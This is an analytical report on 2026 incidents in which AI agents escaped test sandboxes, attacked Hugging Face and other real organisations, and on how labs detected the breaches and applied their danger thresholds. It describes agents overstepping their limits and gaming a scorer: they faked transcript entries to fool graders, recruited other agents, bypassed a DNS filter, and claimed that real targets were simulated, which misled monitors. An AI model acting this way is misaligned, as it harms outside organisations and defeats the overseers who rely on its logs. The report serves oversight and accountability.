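OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and a copy of the main message board.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in it.

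The agents also organised themselves. One with a large budget assigned work to others and appointed recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. The group learned things about the test this way that even a long-running agent probably could not have learned alone, so testing one agent's abilities would not have revealed the group's.

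Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

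This account differs from OpenAI's on two points. The first is why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its first public statement (July 21, 2026) that the agents were after test solutions. Hugging Face read the attack as an attempt to cheat the evaluation, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but lacked a way to make it look as if they had earned it. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their method, so most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

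The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, the investigators' software labeled about 60% as seeking the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions. OpenAI's August post comes closer to this view and adds that the effort was pointless. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so many agents could have passed days earlier by submitting it.

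If the agents broke the rules only to get answers, OpenAI could help prevent it by hiding the answers better. But agents trying to look honest to an automated checker have a reason to attack the checker and its records.

The second difference is over whether the agents tampered with those records. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found fake entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another or altered the output. These were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible. The two statements could both be true if the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither account makes this clear. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and the investigators found little sign that the agents meant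 to deceive people, but the same method of faking a transcript would work just as well on a human reader.

The independent investigation is seriously limited as evidence of who knew what. It covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all its data came from July 7 or later. It did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, the earlier episodes in training or the effectiveness of the safeguards. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not confirm it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had so much text to read that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They acknowledge that it might have misled them without their noticing.

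Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents, any code and the messages the agents left for each other in the preceding months. The accompanying post does quote some messages. OpenAI also publishes some agents' reasoning from when they broke out, but it leaves out its staff's reasoning when they let the test continue, which is a more important omission for judging the company's conduct.

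### Would the safeguards in OpenAI's products have stopped it?

After the incident, OpenAI tested the protections it had left out of the evaluation. The filters in its products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. Its auto-review system, a second model that checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested it on.

OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the production setup (the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get). OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one passage of its report. In another, it credits the setup of Codex, its coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary.

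OpenAI has monitors that scan a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These results are good evidence that OpenAI already had methods that could detect the behaviour and had not used them where the danger was greatest. They are weaker evidence that the methods would have prevented the attack.

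The filters are the least convincing case, because they flag hacking, which the agents were supposed to be doing. OpenAI had turned them off because blocking every attempt would have ended the test along with the attack. Monitoring the agents' reasoning doesn't have this drawback, since the model can still show its full ability while someone watches.

OpenAI writes that the tendency "can" drop 100-fold, which describes a favourable result more than a typical one. If the same reduction had applied to participation in the message board, which the test did not measure, about 12 agents would have remained instead of 1,200. Even that few could matter, since a single agent started the main board and a single agent found the 14 credentials. But a dozen agents might never have formed a group large enough to do what 700 did.

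OpenAI also improved the monitor for its retrospective reviews after the investigation had shown it what to look for, and a monitor adjusted to a known incident may do worse on the next one. Most importantly, an alert only helps if someone acts on it. OpenAI's responders received the June 27 alert two weeks before the breach and understood much of what it meant, so another alert in July would have helped only if they had made a different decision. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause severe cases unless they can quickly rule out a false alarm, which addresses this weakness more directly than better detection does.

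### Did staff get used to the warnings or fail to pass them on?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are different failures, and a different explanation fits each.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights, beginning in 1981. They had not expected the damage, but each time they analysed it, they concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and cleared the shuttle to fly again. Gradually they came to treat the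 damage as normal. Vaughan concluded that people had mostly followed the rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted with each safe return. She rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

It appears that on June 27 the responders knew agents were communicating across sandboxes and using a shared service to get into the network, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop them. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so a network scan could easily seem like part of the exercise. OpenAI's researchers were also used to models that cheat. The company describes reward hacking as a common problem and notes that it sometimes wants agents to find shortcuts.

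But normalisation needs people who see the same anomaly repeatedly and grow more tolerant of it. Vaughan could follow one community of engineers through years of flight reviews. OpenAI's record covers eight weeks and does not show that the team from May, the responders in June and the leaders in July had any members in common. One lenient decision in June is not enough to establish a pattern, and staff took the service down within hours of discovering the takeover on July 5.

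A lack of communication better explains what happened in July. By July 5, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, one in late May and one on June 27, but the leaders handling the outage did not know it existed. Knowing about it would have given them good reason to ask what else the agents had shared and whether a rebuilt Artifactory would only give the agents another place to communicate. OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment, and notes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer may treat it as a flaw to patch, while an alignment researcher would see a model learning to evade its limits.

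But the people who advised continuing on June 27 had the important facts, so poor communication can't explain their advice. They may not have known about May, but their own findings were enough to justify a pause. Most likely, the staff misjudged the danger in June, and their findings then didn't reach the people who needed them in July. Vaughan's account allows for both kinds of failure. She used "structural secrecy" to describe how an organisation's division of labour can hide a danger from its members without anyone trying to conceal it.

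On September 29, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that new models lacked proper monitoring during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article. The employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and that the company added no security measures. In its August account, OpenAI acknowledged missed signals and weak escalation but did not mention such a warning. If the employees are right, the concern about monitoring reached people who could act on it, and they put the schedule first. That would weaken both explanations of why the evaluations ran without monitors, although it would not explain why the on-call staff decided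 as they did in June.

OpenAI says the signals look clearer in hindsight. It wrote in the technical report that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and in the post published the same day that they should have. Vaughan similarly writes that the shuttle's warning signs, which look obvious after the disaster, had seemed mixed, weak or routine to the people who saw them at the time. This is a fair defence of the team that noticed something odd in May. OpenAI later reviewed millions of runs to understand how the behaviour had developed, and the team could not have learned that from a few transcripts.

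It is a weaker defence of the decision in June, because the responders had already found agents exchanging messages between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. They therefore knew that the isolation the test depended on had failed, without needing to foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

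## How long does it take a lab to learn what its own models have done?

Labs usually take months to learn what their models have done. In the incidents from January to July 2026 with known dates, labs took between nine days and about eight months to understand that a model had broken into someone else's systems. Most of that time passed before anyone looked. Anthropic found three break-ins within two days of starting to search its test records in July, and the oldest dated from April.

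Detection lag is the time between an event and the moment the people able to stop it understand what happened. Disclosure, when the lab tells the victim or the public, can come weeks later. The table gives a range where only the month of an event or its discovery is public.

| Incident | Event | First internal sign | Lab understood | Public disclosure | Detection lag | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
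| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | August | September | 6–8 months | 7–9 months |
| Anthropic: oldest of three breaches | April | July 23 | July 24 | July 30 | 85–114 days | 91–120 days |
| Google: three Gemini intrusions | May | Late July | Unknown | September 18 | Unknown; 7–13 weeks to first sign | 110–140 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Probably late July | Unknown | August | Unknown | Unknown |
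| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | August 11 | September 24 | 54 days | 98 days |
| OpenAI: New South Wales bushfire data | June | September 29 | About October 1 | October 2 | 93–122 days | 94–123 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | About May 26 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | 10 days |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | By September 25 | At most 5 days | At most 5 days |

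Many of these discoveries followed from the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's public admission on July 21 prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later. On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular, the contractor whose test environment the models had used. Irregular said it notified all relevant labs in late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google may therefore have learned of its break-ins because Anthropic had looked for its own, although Irregular was also investigating. OpenAI searched its older runs for other victims and found the Medicare intrusion.

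### Logs that nobody had read closely

Anthropic's breaches happened in capture-the-flag exercises. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a flag, but this time from a fictional company's computers. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the test machines were online.

Anthropic had the evidence all along because it had kept the transcripts. Its review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations, four of them against the same company. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene.

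Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package within about an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already run it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic, by contrast, had no working check on whether a test had reached the real internet.

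Even a large search can miss an incident. Anthropic's July review relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed one set. Staff found it in August only because they were gathering transcripts for METR, an outside group that was going to investigate the breaches. The set contained the January break-in, Anthropic's oldest known incident.

### When a model writes that its target is fake

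In July Anthropic described the breaches as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It said Claude had attacked real companies because the model believed they were part of the exercise. After studying the three cases further, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation.

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, even while it looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the session, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

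Anthropic also replayed the session from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, close to the earlier rate. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

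Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The replays are also imperfect evidence, because they start partway through a session and use another Claude model to simulate some of the responses.

The finding matters for detection because labs use AI monitors to read what their models write. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led them to treat the attack as harmless. A network log would still record a connection to a real address, whatever the model wrote. So when Anthropic later widened its search, it had good reason to scan for public internet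 addresses before asking Claude to review the results.

### Break-ins on a contractor's machines

Google's model Gemini broke into three companies in May during another exercise run by Irregular. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and internet access was on by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Sabin reports that it stopped after identifying the companies as real. Google apparently learned of the break-ins only about two months later, when Irregular notified it.

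Irregular confirmed that the same security issues had led to incidents with other labs' models. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Under such an arrangement, a lab can easily assume that the contractor has checked the connection, while the contractor assumes that the lab is reading the transcripts. Meta's incident also occurred in tests run by Irregular. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* confirms Meta's disclosure that a model had reached a real organisation, but the date of the incident remains unknown.

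Google knew about Gemini's intrusions into three companies for about seven weeks before it told the public, and did so only after journalists asked. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* relays Google's defence that the intrusions caused no damage and resembled a bug bounty, in which a company invites ethical hackers to look for flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because these companies had not invited Gemini. Google did contact them, so it was mainly the public that it left uninformed.

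Outside testers can also shorten the lag. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it identified several actions that went beyond the test range. In one, according to OpenAI, the model used a public service to try to make a server inside the test reachable from the internet. The attempt failed, but the Institute still classed it as unsanctioned because the model had used real outside services that its task did not require.

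### The Medicare portal: 54 days to find out, 30 more to tell

In June OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, an Australian state. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

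The task was ordinary research, so nobody had a reason to expect an attack, and this seems to have been one of the runs that OpenAI did not yet monitor. The company found the intrusion on August 11 (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*) and took another 30 days to report it.

At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time, OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until September 19, nine days after the email. OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the break-in, counting both dates in the same time zone. The widely quoted figure of 84 days, which Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email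 agency* repeats, combines an American date with an Australian one.

Better monitoring would not have removed the 30-day delay, because OpenAI already knew about the intrusion. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company had learned it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That suggests OpenAI had been waiting for a fuller picture. Even so, its email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while its later statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The table therefore gives August 11 as the day OpenAI knew about the intrusion, although the company learned its full extent later.

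In the next Australian case, OpenAI discovered on September 29 that agents had accessed non-public bushfire data through a New South Wales government website in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state government after a 48-hour review. Notification took two days, down from 30, but detection took at least 93 days because OpenAI was still working through old records.

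### What a count of incidents measures

The public learns about an incident only if somebody searches for it or a victim complains, so the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look as well as on how the models behave. Suppose two labs each have 50 break-ins by their models in a year. One lab reviews all its runs and finds 45, while the other reviews a tenth of its runs with the same care and finds four or five. The second lab looks about ten times safer, although its models behaved just as badly.

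The lags in the table have a similar bias: they come only from incidents that someone noticed, so the true lags are probably longer. If a model broke into a company in February and nobody has noticed, the detection lag is already long and still growing, but the case is not in the table. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, so it will miss any earlier incidents.

A count of incidents is more useful when the lab also reports how much it searched. After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic expanded its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests, because many of the added transcripts didn't involve hacking and were less likely to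 contain a break-in.

OpenAI's search is larger and unfinished. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the company is working back month by month through 50 petabytes of records, which costs more than $500,000 a day. It has notified over 100 organisations, but it also sends notices when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public, so a notice does not necessarily mean there was a breach.

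The order in which a lab publishes incidents can also mislead the public about what its models have done. On September 16 OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour, including one about a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data. According to Hürriyet Daily News, OpenAI said the reports did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. The Medicare case was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for over a month. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's reporting rules put cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". If so, the public will tend to hear first about incidents that affected nobody outside the company.

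These problems affect a figure in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who accuses the company of testing its models without adequate safeguards, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The total depends heavily on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack counts as one, although about 700 agents took part. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, one of which affected 15 outside systems.

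If all 80 are genuine, they are a minimum, and they show that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. They do not show how often OpenAI's models misbehave, because the company's review covers billions of runs and is unfinished. They also do not show that the problem is getting worse, since the total can rise as the search continues even if newer models behave better.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. The figure of 80 can't settle that dispute. For a fair comparison, each lab would need to review a random sample of similar runs with equal care, then publish how many runs it reviewed and how many incidents it found. Comparing raw totals would penalise the labs that search hardest and discourage the others from looking.

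### A much faster catch in September

On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI says its monitor caught the agent. The company stopped the affected run, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed the incident by September 25, so it detected the agent's actions within five days, compared with 54 days for the Medicare portal.

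The agent still reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it, so OpenAI's isolation had failed again, but this time the company was monitoring the agent. The case supports the view that the earlier lags were long mainly because nobody had looked, not because the behaviour was hard to recognise. However, the evidence comes only from OpenAI, and one success doesn't show how many similar attempts the monitor missed. To estimate that, OpenAI would have to use a different method to search a sample of the runs its monitor didn't flag.

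## Who decides that a danger threshold has been reached?

The company that built the model decides. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board can reverse it, but the Preparedness Framework gives nobody outside the company a vote. This mattered in 2026 because OpenAI's rules were ambiguous in three important cases, and each time the stricter reading would have required more of the company.

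### What "High" and "Critical" require

A model reaches either level in hacking by meeting one of two conditions. The definition of Critical refers to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws the software's makers do not yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | With no human involved, finds flaws in many hardened critical systems in real use and builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for them |
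| Alternative condition | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Devises and carries out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft; add safeguards against misuse for external deployment and against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

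In an appendix, OpenAI describes what adequate safeguards for a High model might look like, such as logging an agent's actions in a database that nobody can edit. The appendix has no equivalent for a Critical model, so OpenAI has to write the standard that would end a halt and then judge whether it has met that standard.

Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. It decides by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard the framework does not quantify.

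The group has little independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The leaders can accept whatever risk remains and decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can demand information and review decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear how many the group sees.

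### GPT-5.3-Codex and the question of autonomy

OpenAI had some warning that a model would soon reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that its models' scores on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it was already planning as though each new model could reach High. It had about two months to settle what High would require before it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first at that level, in early February 2026.

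The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when a model has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's system card.

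The dispute is over how to read two neighbouring columns of a table in the framework. In the column on the risks of a High model, OpenAI warns that models that bypass sandboxing or monitoring are dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The next column lists the required safeguards, including those against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI applies the autonomy condition to the misalignment safeguards as well, while the Midas Project does not.

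The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Its safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", and staff are supposed to identify how harm could happen before they choose protections. If the risk arises only in a model that can work alone for long periods, it makes sense to require the safeguard only for such a model.

But the framework's appendix fits the Midas Project's reading better. It lists five arguments OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. Including this argument makes sense if every High model must meet the requirement and weak autonomy is one way to meet it. On OpenAI's reading, a model with weak autonomy would never face the requirement, so the argument would have almost no use.

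On either reading, OpenAI could use the model widely if it lacked long-range autonomy. In practice, the readings differ in how strong the evidence has to be. The appendix calls for tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously" in the dangerous way the framework describes. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also acknowledged having no definitive test. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

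The definitions also overlap. A model can reach High by automating a whole cyberattack, and OpenAI gives a cyberattack as an example of what a model with long-range autonomy could carry out undirected. A model that reaches High this way comes close to having long-range autonomy by definition. OpenAI's position is easier to defend if GPT-5.3-Codex reached High by finding and exploiting flaws, or if OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. In September, OpenAI referred to the first model it "treated as" High, which suggests some caution in the rating.

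The Midas Project's reading of the text is better, but it does not establish a breach. The requirement concerns large-scale internal use, so the allegation also depends on how widely OpenAI's staff used the model. The timing of the clarification is easier to criticise, because OpenAI explained its interpretation in a document published with the product that benefited from it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI appeared to be avoiding an admission that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

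### Did the model behind the July intrusion reach Critical?

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Several safety specialists argued that the unreleased research model responsible for most of the activity had reached Critical. Nolan (2026) asked OpenAI about this for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, and a spokesperson promised a technical report but did not answer the question.

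The table compares the agents' recorded conduct with each element of the definition. A model meets the definition if it meets every element of either of the two conditions.

| Condition | Element | What the agents did | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits | Working zero-day exploits | Used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet | Yes |
| | "Of all severity levels" | No known exploit of the deepest part of an operating system | Unproven |
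| | Many hardened, critical systems | Took over a shared service and a research cluster at OpenAI; ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers | Doubtful: many machines, but only two organisations |
| | No human intervention | Attacked without anyone directing them | Yes |
| Novel attack | Novel strategy from start to finish | Went from closed sandboxes to another company's servers, coordinating through an improvised message board | Probably |
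| | Hardened targets | Broke into Hugging Face, partly with credentials that someone had exposed | Arguable |
| | Only a high-level goal | Chose the target themselves | Not literally |

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading of the definition put the models at Critical. But he pointed out that the phrase "of all severity levels" is open to dispute. It might require a model to show it can produce even the most serious exploits, such as one that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system. On that reading, the July attack doesn't show whether the research model met the zero-day condition, because the definition concerns what a model can do, and agents use only the exploits they need.

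However, the phrase does not appear in the novel-attack condition, so doubt about severity cannot settle whether the threshold was reached. OpenAI's framework lists, among the most serious threats, attacks that use "novel methods of command-and-control", meaning new ways for attackers to direct the machines they have taken over. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack through notes in a package storage service seems a good example.

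The requirement for a high-level goal fits this case less neatly. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, but the agents themselves decided to attack Hugging Face. If a model that attacks a target on request is Critical, one that does so without a request should hardly rank lower. The rule seems to have been written with a malicious user in mind, and its wording poorly fits an agent that sets its own goals.

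The framework assesses a model with tools and the best available supporting software, and anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run more, so it would be a weak defense for OpenAI to say that no single agent did all this. OpenAI's best argument may be that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, since the agents found 14 working credentials in a public dataset. Without a definition of "hardened", an outsider cannot tell whether that argument is right.

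*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) states that OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, at High. OpenAI later said that Astra, which had no part in the attack, was the first model it had designated Critical. This implies that the research model did not receive that label, but OpenAI did not give an assessment of the model in either announcement or explain why it fell short of Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if the attack did not reach the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works.

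Even without a Critical designation, OpenAI responded immediately after the incident by no longer running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI could choose the scope and length of these pauses itself, whereas a Critical designation would have required a halt under the framework until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard.

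The incident also reopened the February dispute. The agents had worked for days without direction, so OpenAI could hardly argue again that its models lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were now. OpenAI could answer that the clause covers only "large-scale internal deployment" and the agents were taking a test. The framework does not define that phrase. Tens of thousands of agents are large-scale, but OpenAI now treats testing as research, a separate stage from internal deployment.

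### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

OpenAI was much more cautious with Astra. On August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls, without waiting to confirm that the model had reached the threshold.

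On September 1, OpenAI made that finding. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

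These assessments address the severity of exploits much more directly than the attack on Hugging Face does. They suggest what OpenAI would accept as evidence for "all severity levels". They also provide the best reason to rank the July model lower, since OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol. But OpenAI also describes it as more capable, and has not published the research model's results on the same tests.

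OpenAI began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. The framework permits such a release if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI decided that they did. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The framework doesn't specify an adequate refusal rate, and OpenAI relies on filters and monitors to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

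The precaution led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and limit access to its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the company expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI is therefore capable of choosing a classification that slows its development and inconveniences its users. But it made this choice weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when journalists and campaigners were already asking about the threshold, so it is hard to know whether it would have done the same without the attack and the questions.

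Even here, OpenAI had to interpret its own rule. If a model that *might* be Critical should count as Critical, the framework required a halt on August 7. OpenAI instead continued the Astra work that met its new controls. It could argue that those controls were the Critical standard the framework required it to specify, or that no halt was due before the finding on September 1. Both arguments are reasonable, and the framework doesn't favour either.

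### The risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

The third dispute arose from OpenAI's second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which California's SB 53 requires the company to follow. The framework sets out three risk tiers for each of three categories: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It has no tiers yet for a fourth category, harmful manipulation.

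In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by leaving the tiers out of its reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra neither mention the tiers nor have sections for the document's risk categories. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated these models, remained its foundation.

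The text partly supports each side. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". It promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but does not expressly promise to include the tier. But it also says it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm for all three categories that have tiers, so a reader would expect some trace of those estimates in the published details.

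For hacking, the omission makes little practical difference. Tier 3 uses almost the same words as Critical, so anyone can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. The similar wording also makes it hard to argue that avoiding the omission was impracticable, since OpenAI had already made the judgement.

OpenAI has no loss-of-control rating to translate into a tier. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for models that speed up AI research, which is one route to losing control, but treats abilities such as undermining safeguards as research topics without thresholds. A tier would be especially useful for Astra because it would indicate whether OpenAI thinks the model could defeat one of the safeguards used to contain it. Tier 2 describes a model that can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of the reasoning it writes before it acts, and OpenAI uses this kind of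 monitoring to contain Astra. Outsiders need the loss-of-control tier most, but the words "exploratory" and "practicable" give OpenAI its best excuse for leaving it out.

OpenAI's two rulebooks also complicate the February dispute. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The Frontier Governance Framework does not repeat that clause. It calls for "appropriate" measures and mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law, while Nolan described the Preparedness Framework in July as a voluntary commitment. If that is right, the Preparedness Framework's more specific requirement may now be harder to enforce than the general one.

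### The reported end of the Preparedness team

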